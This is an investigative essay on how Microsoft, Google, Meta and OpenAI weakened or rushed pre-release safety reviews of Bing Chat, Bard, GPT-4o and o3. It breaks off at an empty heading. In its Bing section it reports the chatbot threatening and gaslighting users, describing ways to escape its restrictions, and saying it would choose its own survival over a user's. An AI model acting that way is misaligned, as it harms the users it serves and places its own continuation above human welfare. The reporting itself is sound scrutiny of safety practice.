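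On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) recounted the exchange in the Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed."

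Other posts in the thread described similar behavior. Futurism described an exchange dated 5 December in which the chatbot insisted that Elon Musk did not own Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation. A second user, who claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January, posted a reply from the chatbot that ended "You are human, and I am bot", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. If the dates are right, the problem lasted at least several weeks and affected more than one person.

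Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but a hoax is unlikely. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Items tagged bing* that the thread showed the same arguing and gaslighting that became famous in February. A hoaxer would have had to guess in November both the codename and the conversational style of a product Microsoft had not announced.

The thread is weaker evidence of what Microsoft knew. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to it, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered had "no idea what's going on", so the complaint may have gone no further than a support worker who had never heard of Sydney. But Microsoft was running the test, and companies run such tests to learn about users' experience with a product, so the forum was probably not its only source of feedback.

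Microsoft described Sydney as "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". Spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that the company had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020 and that insights from those tests had helped inform the new Bing. Semafor noted that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the tests or what it might have learned from them.

This explanation partly supports a claim of ignorance. If the hostile replies came from an older model, Microsoft could reasonably have hoped that a newer and more capable one would behave better. But the company also says it used what it learned in India, and it seems unlikely to have learned much from users there without hearing that the chatbot was sometimes abusive.

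### OpenAI's advice to go slower

OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft a warning closer to what users later experienced. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move more slowly in adding its technology to Bing. The version of GPT-4 that Microsoft planned to use reportedly needed further training, and OpenAI said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, which summarized the story, dates the warning to early 2023, so Microsoft had about five weeks at most to act on it before the preview opened.

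Bing's use of GPT-4 is well established. GeekWire reported that on the day OpenAI unveiled the model in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of it for five weeks. The claim about OpenAI's advice to Microsoft rests on anonymous sources, who spoke after Bing's failures had become famous, when having predicted them would have made anyone at OpenAI look good. Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied the claim, saying that it "doesn't comment on rumors or speculation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

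OpenAI was also a competitor. Engadget describes the two companies' sales teams making overlapping pitches to the same customers, and OpenAI's chatbot was then getting the attention that Microsoft wanted for Bing. Microsoft's managers might have suspected that the advice was self-interested, but the reporting contains no evidence that they did.

If the Journal's account is accurate, the people who made the model had told Microsoft that this particular version was likely to say bizarre things, so Microsoft was not simply unaware of the problem. But "bizarre" is vague, and could describe either an irrelevant reply or a declaration of love.

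### What users found

Microsoft's launch demonstration was already full of errors, according to *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post published eight days later. By then, people on the waiting list were getting access. Bing Chat argued with them, described ways to escape its restrictions, and tried to persuade Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. It told another user that if it had to choose between that user's survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own."

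Microsoft soon imposed a limit of five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of search and AI, said very long sessions confused the model. The chatbot also began declining questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

Microsoft's quick introduction of a limit on conversation length is some of the better evidence for its account. Such a limit is easy to add and needs no new training, so a company that knew its chatbot became hostile in long sessions could have launched with one and avoided much of the embarrassment. Microsoft did not, which suggests that the people in charge had not understood how bad long conversations could get. They may instead have known and left the limit out because it made the product less appealing, but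 they accepted that drawback within two weeks of the launch.

Session length does not fully explain these quarrels. Gupta traced Sydney's rudeness to the comparison with Sophia, and the December argument began when a user corrected a fact. A cap on session length leaves less room for a quarrel to escalate, but a tester could have looked for quarrels by contradicting the chatbot.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Even if he was right, users in India were already using the chatbot before the launch, and they had described the behavior 11 weeks before it.

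### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to examine advanced models before release. Microsoft described the process in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one must be reviewed before its first release or its later deployment in a product. Staff document how they have identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then separately reviews the model as part of the finished product, where it can also test filters and other precautions. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4, among other models.

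In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a June 2024 New York Times article, also published by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He added that the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

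Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. His mention of a predecessor is puzzling, since Microsoft's own update dates the board's processes to 2021. The companies may have changed the board's name or membership.

Microsoft's denial initially made Kokotajlo's story look weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it his only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft disputed it. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, from April 2026, says Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article summarizes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on internal documents and more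 than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If that is correct, OpenAI objected to Microsoft's haste at least twice, first over the test and then over the launch.

The New Yorker's account also suggests that OpenAI communicated poorly about the test internally. Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

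Microsoft's reversal makes its 2023 explanation of Sydney less convincing. The codename may well date from 2020, but Microsoft could have reused it for a new model, and at some point in 2022 it was testing GPT-4 on users in the same country. Nobody has publicly established which model wrote the replies that Gupta posted. If it was an older one, Microsoft had a reason to think the problem was in the past, but if it was an early GPT-4, Microsoft had already seen the failure in nearly the same system it released in February.

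### The testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

The India deployment came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in federal court in Oakland, California. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that the deployment came before the board's review. She said that the model itself was not a great risk and that the precedent was what mattered.

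Campbell's testimony is useful evidence that the review came late, but much weaker evidence that Microsoft ignored a dangerous fault, because she was concerned about whether companies would follow their own procedures once models became more powerful. A board that had reviewed the model on time might have approved it.

Musk's lawyers called Campbell to help argue that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, so they had a reason to bring out testimony that made its safety work look poor. That motive doesn't undermine what she said about India, and neither do her answers to OpenAI's side, which got her to compare OpenAI favorably with Musk's own AI company and questioned her about money. According to Piedmont Exedra, she acknowledged on cross-examination that commercial AI products need huge amounts of computing power, of the sort OpenAI obtained through its deals with Microsoft, but added that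 this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Some reports merge the India deployment with a separate dispute about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman had released that model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct, but Molo had asked him to assume the allegations were true, so his testimony is not evidence that they were.

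The two disputes are easy to confuse because both concern a missing review and some of the same people. McCauley, who had learned of the India test informally, also said in a video deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from other former OpenAI leaders, including Mira Murati, to attack Altman's credibility. But the GPT-4 Turbo dispute is about Altman's honesty inside OpenAI. It has no bearing on what Microsoft knew when it launched Bing Chat, because OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo months later.

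A California jury ruled against Musk, according to a headline listed in Feedbagel's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*. The verdict does not settle whether Microsoft should have waited for the safety board, because the claim was breach of charitable trust. The judge had told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*.

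### Whether the warnings reached the people who approved the launch

There is strong evidence that Microsoft knew before the launch that Bing Chat could give false answers. Galactica and ChatGPT had already done so in public, Microsoft's staff had raised the problem, and the Bing team had tried to reduce it. Kevin Scott said on a podcast in the week of the launch that Microsoft would probably still make mistakes with the new Bing, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's update for the UK summit names Scott as a co-chair of its Responsible AI Council, where senior leaders settle difficult questions about AI. At least one very senior executive therefore expected errors and was comfortable accepting that risk at launch.

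Scott also said that Microsoft had not met as much internal resistance to OpenAI's breakthrough "as you would imagine". That does not fit well with the documents the Times described. He may have been playing down the objections in public, or they may have been softened before they reached him.

The case is weaker for hostility. Microsoft knew that a chatbot could turn offensive, because Tay had done so in 2016, and Scott described that failure as the reason the company took these problems seriously. Users in India had later encountered hostility in a Microsoft product. It is less clear whether such reports reached the people who approved the release. Kokotajlo's account is the best evidence that reports of strange behavior reached a body with a say over release, but he was repeating what others had told him. The Journal reported that OpenAI warned "Microsoft" but did not identify anyone who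 received the warning. No public email, memo or minutes show that Nadella, Scott or another approver read about an abusive chatbot before 7 February.

There is also no good evidence that anyone senior understood how severe the problem was. Microsoft said in its update that its testers included people who "extensively probed" the application for risks in ordinary use, as well as people who tried to break it. If they did this well, they should have encountered at least some of the behavior Gupta did. Their reports would show whether they did, and how often. Without those reports, it remains plausible that Microsoft didn't know how badly Bing Chat would behave, though it probably knew that it would misbehave to some degree.

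### How far competition explains the timing

According to the Journal, OpenAI told Microsoft about ChatGPT a few weeks before launching it, while Microsoft was still working OpenAI's technology into Bing. Some employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, and some executives had misgivings about the timing. Others thought Bing could benefit from seeing how the public used ChatGPT. The fear is direct evidence that people at Microsoft saw a disadvantage in coming second, but the reporting does not show that they moved Bing's launch date because of it.

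The Times goes further, reporting that ChatGPT's success made Microsoft and Google willing to take greater risks with their ethical guidelines. Its most vivid document about Microsoft is the email in which Schillace also claimed that the first company to introduce a product becomes the long-term winner, and that in some cases "the difference is measured in weeks". But he wrote that after Bing Chat had launched, and Microsoft had committed to the technology before ChatGPT existed. Nadella had tried OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu, and had then pushed every product team to adopt AI.

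Nadella publicly treated Google as the rival, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google had no chatbot on the market, so Microsoft was trying to exploit a lead rather than catch up. That is still release pressure to the extent that Microsoft expected to lose its lead, and it had good reason to expect that, since Google announced Bard the same week.

Nadella also had a reason to release Bing Chat that did not depend on competition. At the launch, he gave the reasoning behind iterative deployment, saying that developers must shape AI around human preferences and social norms and that "you're not going to do that in a lab" (Fortune, 2023).

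The failures also did Microsoft little harm. According to Engadget, Bing's traffic rose 15% after the chatbot arrived, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. Microsoft could not have known those figures before the release, but ChatGPT's popularity had already given it reason to expect that failures would do little harm.

The India test weakens the claim that ChatGPT caused Microsoft's haste. Users there were talking to Sydney by 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. If the test already included the unreviewed version of GPT-4, Microsoft was bypassing a safety review before ChatGPT had given it any reason to hurry. Its tolerance for risk would already have been high, and ChatGPT could at most have raised it. Two launch schedules for Bing Chat, one from before 30 November and one from after, would show whether ChatGPT brought the date forward, but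 neither has appeared in the press reports or the trial coverage.

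## How Google lowered its release threshold for Bard

Before ChatGPT came out, Google had chatbots but kept them from the general public. It released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, although two of its own reviewers had advised against it. Leaked documents and insiders describe several changes that Google made to its review process between the two launches. These accounts make Bard better evidence than Bing Chat of how a rival's launch can change the risk a company accepts.

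### Why Google had held its chatbots back

After Google decided that Meena was too risky to release, it developed another conversational model, LaMDA. When Google announced LaMDA in 2021, it warned that people could misuse the model and that the model might repeat biased, hateful or misleading information. From August 2022, consumers could try a limited version in an experimental app.

*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, from an interview four weeks before ChatGPT's launch. He said Google did not want to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "at this stage", because that would not be responsible. This is good evidence of Google's earlier position, since he could not have been reacting to ChatGPT. But he ruled out only a release without controls, and Google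 could later argue that Bard had some.

Google was also afraid of embarrassment. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blamed concerns about public relations and the memory of Microsoft's Tay for LaMDA not being released, according to Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. At a staff meeting in December 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, cited "reputational risk" and said the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", as Entrepreneur reported. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, that one of the company's mistakes was being "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

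Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Google employees told The Washington Post, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, that a single chatbot answer reduces valuable advertising space and could increase Google's liability if the answer proved harmful. At a federal antitrust trial in 2023, the Justice Department argued that Google had held back generative AI for fear of losing its search monopoly. Google executives testified that they had gone slowly because the technology was dangerous, Fortune (2023) reported. The department pointed to how fast Google launched its AI tools once Microsoft began competing. That speed doesn't prove that Google already had a finished product, because a company can also launch quickly by releasing an unfinished one.

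A rival's launch affects these motives differently. If Google was worried about harm to users, ChatGPT gave it no reason to worry less. If it was worried about embarrassment, ChatGPT's popularity was reassuring. And if it was protecting search, it now had a reason to launch, because another company's chatbot was threatening the business anyway.

Google may have been planning a release anyway. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Post that the company had planned to release it fully at the end of 2022. Ghahramani's interview suggests that any such plan had stalled by November.

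### The code red

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", meaning that answering a competitor took priority over other work. The Deccan Herald republished a January 2023 New York Times report that drew on a slide presentation and on people with knowledge of the company's plans. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products during 2023.

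Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council's members that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she told her staff that Walker had called this "the company priority", asked the executives for their concerns and said, "Let's get in line." She also said that some executives had promised to maintain safety standards. Walker's words, as quoted in the article that Communications Today republished, come from Gennai's recollection, but she gave her account to colleagues before any public dispute about Bard's review.

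According to the Times, the slide presentation also described changes to the review process:

- A fast-track review called the "Green Lane" would push employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly.
- Google would find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews.
- The company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

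Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He had an interest in making a competitor look careless, but other slides support his reading. Google's priorities for a planned demonstration of chatbot search included getting facts right and eliminating misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation, for example by blocking certain words, rather than prevent them.

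It is unclear which of these standards Google applied to Bard. Google's February announcement of Bard mentioned search several times. *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* (Elias, 2023) reports, based on a recording, that Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, told employees a month later that "Bard is not search". If Google treated Bard as separate from search, the lower bar would presumably have applied. There is no evidence that Google drew the distinction in order to apply that bar.

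Meanwhile, Google stayed cautious in public. James Manyika, a senior vice president, told a conference that such technologies came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Google's leaders clearly knew in general terms what could go wrong.

### Readiness scores and the "experiment" label

The most specific evidence of a lower threshold comes from an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

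Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. In December 2022 Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Engineers still had to reach 100% in categories such as child safety. But on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested they might not have to reach 99%. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something," she said.

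If each point on the scale counts equally, the tolerated shortfall would grow from 1 point to between 15 and 20 points. However, outsiders cannot convert that into a number of biased answers, because Google has not published how it calculated the scores. Bard's own scores are not public either. The figures also concern fairness, whereas most complaints about Bard were about false answers. Gennai's advice shows that competition made Google willing to compromise on a safety score, but not that anyone set a lower number for accuracy.

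Bloomberg's sources also said that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. The label was partly a genuine warning, since users who know a chatbot is unreliable may check its answers. It was also a way to limit the damage to Google from Bard's failures without making them less frequent. At the staff meeting in March, Pichai said it was "super important to acknowledge the limitations" of such products. Krawczyk admitted there that Google could not stop people from using Bard like search, so the company did not expect the label to keep them from relying on it for facts.

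The staff who might have objected had less influence by then. Current and former workers told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs, in Google's layoffs that January. Google laid off about 12,000 people, so the losses alone do not prove that the company singled the team out.

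### What testers found

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's Bing event, but at first offered it only to selected outside testers. A promotional video included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Elias reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 9% after the announcement, a loss of roughly $100 billion.

Investors were also worried that Microsoft would take business from Google's search engine, so Google's share price may have fallen because of the error, because Google was behind, or both. Managers could have seen the fall as a reason to delay for more testing or to launch sooner, depending on which cause they blamed.

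Many employees thought Google had hurried. In a meme on an internal message board, one employee called the Bard launch and the layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic", according to Android Authority. At the March meeting, Krawczyk replied to criticism of the launch by saying that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. Pichai said Google had announced Bard in February because the news could have leaked once outsiders were testing it.

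Google tested Bard extensively before launch. Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each "pressure testing" it, CMSWire reported, and managers asked them to rewrite its wrong answers. According to Pichai, about 80,000 employees and 10,000 outsiders had used Bard by the launch (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). If each of those employees had spent the minimum two hours, staff testing would have totaled 160,000 hours.

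Bloomberg saw screenshots in which one Google employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee wrote in a post, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the post, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

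These messages date from before the launch, so they are stronger evidence than the workers' later accounts. They rule out the explanation that Google released Bard without knowing it gave false answers. At least two testers described answers that could kill someone, and the record on Bing Chat includes nothing that severe. The messages do not show how common such answers were. Very few people will ask a chatbot for help while landing a plane, but a new diver might well ask one about diving.

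Google's testers had found this fault, so a shortage of testing doesn't explain why Google shipped it either. More time might have let Google reduce it, but in a television interview the month after the launch, Pichai said that hallucinations were expected and that nobody in the field had solved them (Fortune, 2023). Google could still have held Bard back, as it had held back LaMDA. It also had a way to limit the risk on dangerous topics, because a company can train a chatbot to refuse a question about landing a plane even if it cannot make every answer correct.

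### The disputed risk evaluation

In March two members of Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release because they thought the chatbot was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she had overruled the evaluation.

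Gennai disagreed. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a "limited experimental launch" was appropriate, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

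The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gennai could have added risks to the list while rating the existing ones as less severe, and she does not deny removing the recommendation in either statement the newspapers report. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. If so, the "experiment" label warned users but also took away the reviewers' power to recommend that Google stop.

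Gennai's defense is the best public evidence that Google knowingly accepted the risk. If it is accurate, the people who approved the launch had a written list of Bard's risks that was longer than the reviewers' list. Microsoft's case lacks this link between the known risks and the people who approved the launch. It is still uncertain whether Google's senior leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to block the release, and how serious those leaders thought the risks were. The original evaluation and Gennai's revised version would settle most of this, but neither is public.

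Google's leaders seem to have expected Bard to have flaws. On the day it opened to people on a waiting list, Pichai wrote to employees that users would surprise the company and that "Things will go wrong."

Prakash recounts a mild incident that was one of Bard's first public embarrassments. Security researcher Jane Manchun Wong asked Bard which side it would take in a Justice Department antitrust lawsuit against Google, and it sided with the department.

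### The case for Google's decision

Bloomberg also interviewed employees outside the ethics staff, some of whom believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg published no test results to support them, but the comparison with competitors is plausible. Bard could have been safer than Bing Chat, which had been threatening its users a month earlier, without being very safe.

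Other staff thought the old process had been too slow. A former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers could have such trouble accessing its most advanced models that they often brainstormed with other companies' models instead. Some employees wanted to release new technology as soon as possible so that users' feedback would improve it faster. Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes coming out of 'code red'".

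Google could reasonably lower its threshold by dropping objections based on fear of bad headlines, if the public turned out to be tolerant. Dropping an objection to advice that could kill a diver is harder to defend. Google's old process mixed the two kinds of objection, and much of it was optional. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except those for Google Cloud and for sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. So executives' fear of embarrassment, more than the reviewers, may have kept LaMDA off the market.

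Google's best argument is that it limited the release. The total harm from a product depends on how many people use it and how often it fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test score of 80% means 20% of answers are bad, and a score of 99% means 1% are. A chatbot that scores 80% and has 100,000 users then gives as many bad answers as one that scores 99% and has 2 million users, if each person asks the same number of questions. On that reasoning, Google could have lowered its standard for each answer and still exposed the public to less harm than a careful launch to all its search users would have.

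The argument has two weaknesses. A waiting list reduces the number of people at risk but doesn't protect a user who gets the bad diving advice. Google also meant the limits to be temporary. When it released Bard, it said it would soon put generative AI into search, where a later feature called AI Overviews had public failures. A limited launch is a real precaution if the company will hold back wider release until it has fixed the problems it finds, but the reports on Bard don't describe any such condition.

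### Similar pressure at Meta

Staff at Meta, like those at Google, wanted faster reviews. In January 2023 a Meta employee told The Washington Post that colleagues had been circulating memos asking for quicker approval of AI projects, so that Meta could use the newest technology. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research, replied that Meta always tried to review projects efficiently but that its priority was to make the right decisions.

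This is much weaker evidence than the Google documents. It comes from one anonymous employee, the memos came from staff rather than executives, and the Post's report doesn't show that Meta changed its rules. In describing the memos, the employee mentioned an opportunity in the technology but not a threat from a rival.

Meta's managers had a recent reason to think that caution was a disadvantage. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said that its chatbot BlenderBot had been "boring" because Meta had made it safe, for example by having it change the subject when a user asked about religion. Meta had released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT and got little attention for it. But Meta had also withdrawn Galactica after an outcry two months before the Post's report, so its staff had seen that a careless release could hurt the company too.

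### How far ChatGPT explains the change

Within about seven weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google had convened its review council, told reviewers to consider lower scores and planned a faster approval process. This timing is hard to explain without ChatGPT, because the technology could not have become much safer in seven weeks, and the documents and recordings link the new urgency to ChatGPT.

At the antitrust trial, Elizabeth Reid, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* accused Google of trying to rewrite history. Even if her testimony is true, it doesn't rule out competitive pressure, because it concerns only Microsoft. Google declared the code red in December, about two months before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing.

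Pichai has been more open about the pressure. At the Dreamforce technology conference in 2025, he confirmed the intense internal pressure that followed ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He also said he had been excited rather than afraid "because I knew the window had shifted", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously*. His description of an opportunity rather than a threat fits poorly with a code red, and the slides and the recording from the time deserve more weight.

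At the same event, Pichai suggested when Google would have released its chatbot without a rival. NDTV quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". He said that when ChatGPT came out, Google's version still had many issues and would have been risky to release.

If Pichai was counting from ChatGPT's launch, his remark weakens the claim that competition brought Bard's release forward. Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT, which is also "a few months down the line", so Google might have launched at about the same time anyway. He may instead have meant a few months after Bard's actual release. He was also speaking nearly three years afterwards, to an interviewer who had just reminded the audience that a small company had overtaken Google, and he had good reason to make the delay sound short. The Free Press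 Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 podcast he again rejected the idea that Google had missed the first wave of chatbots, saying that it had withheld its technology over quality and safety.

The evidence that ChatGPT lowered Google's threshold is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed Bard's launch date. A company can release a product on its original date with faults it would once have fixed first. Showing that the date also moved would require finding a launch plan for LaMDA from before 30 November 2022.

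Google's guess that the public would forgive mistakes turned out well for the company. It later renamed Bard Gemini, and by May 2026 about 900 million people were using it regularly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Some of that growth surely came from better models and from Google's ability to put AI into products people already used. But Bard's early mistakes did not keep users away for long, so managers planning a later launch had less reason than Google had in 2022 to fear the embarrassment that had kept LaMDA private.

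## How far testing time shrank, and which failures short testing can miss

A lack of testing time can't explain Bard's launch, but it more plausibly explains some later releases, because testing windows (the time between testers receiving a model and its release) became much shorter after 2023. Even a week is plenty of time to notice that a chatbot gets facts wrong, though it is probably far too little to catch something the chatbot does once in 100,000 conversations.

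### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

Critics of short testing usually compare it with the testing of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of AI, GPT-4 was evaluated for six months before release. The paper recommends more time as models become riskier, and notes that new drugs and aircraft can spend several years in testing.

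Six months of testing did not guarantee good behavior. Bing Chat, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, began insulting its users in February 2023, about five months into red teaming of the model.

The best-documented case of a short testing period is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and what safeguards each level requires. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's tests into a single week to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

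OpenAI disputed part of this. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". An anonymous member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete every test, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". His team had held dry runs in the weeks before and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have little time to study them.

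In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This makes the party look less damning, since OpenAI could have celebrated a launch on 13 May whichever version it released. But under this plan, a bad result would have changed the model without delaying the launch.

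These tests covered only catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Other testing took longer. OpenAI (2024) reported that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess GPT-4o, starting in early March. Many employees were dismayed by the rush but expected the model to pass, and the Post reported no failed tests. So the episode is good evidence of a short testing window, but it isn't an example of a developer shipping a known failure mode.

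Eight days after the launch, and well before the Post's article, OpenAI wrote that it needed to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". That is close to an admission that GPT-4o had too little testing time. However, the company delayed the model's voice feature until the autumn for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

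Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote on X that for years OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024). Altman replied that "we have a lot more to do", according to the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over ChatGPT.

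Leike's criticism carries weight because he had been a senior manager and made it under his own name. But he described a long decline rather than one hurried week, and he blamed products without mentioning a competitor. William Saunders, a research engineer, similarly complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so the pattern he described predates GPT-4o's tests.

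### The reports about o3

In April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI promised more time, the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to test its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the story cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

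The model about to launch was o3, which reasons at length before it answers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the short testing period "reckless" and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also spoken out about Bing's test in India, said AI companies were "all in a rush". He had left OpenAI by then, so his remark is weaker evidence than the tester's.

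Two of the complaints were about what OpenAI tested rather than for how long, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains:

- **Fine-tuning.** OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialized data, to see whether somebody could turn them into a tool for making biological weapons, for example. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models.
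- **Checkpoints.** Testers sometimes received a checkpoint, which is a version of a model saved before its training ends. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different version from the one tested.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When it released o3, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found the model did not reach the "High" level in any of the three risk categories it tracks.

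METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, had more than "just days" to test o3. OpenAI said METR had 15 days, while METR said it had three weeks. METR still called this "a relatively short time" and said that more effort would probably have brought out better performance from the model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

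### What outside testers had

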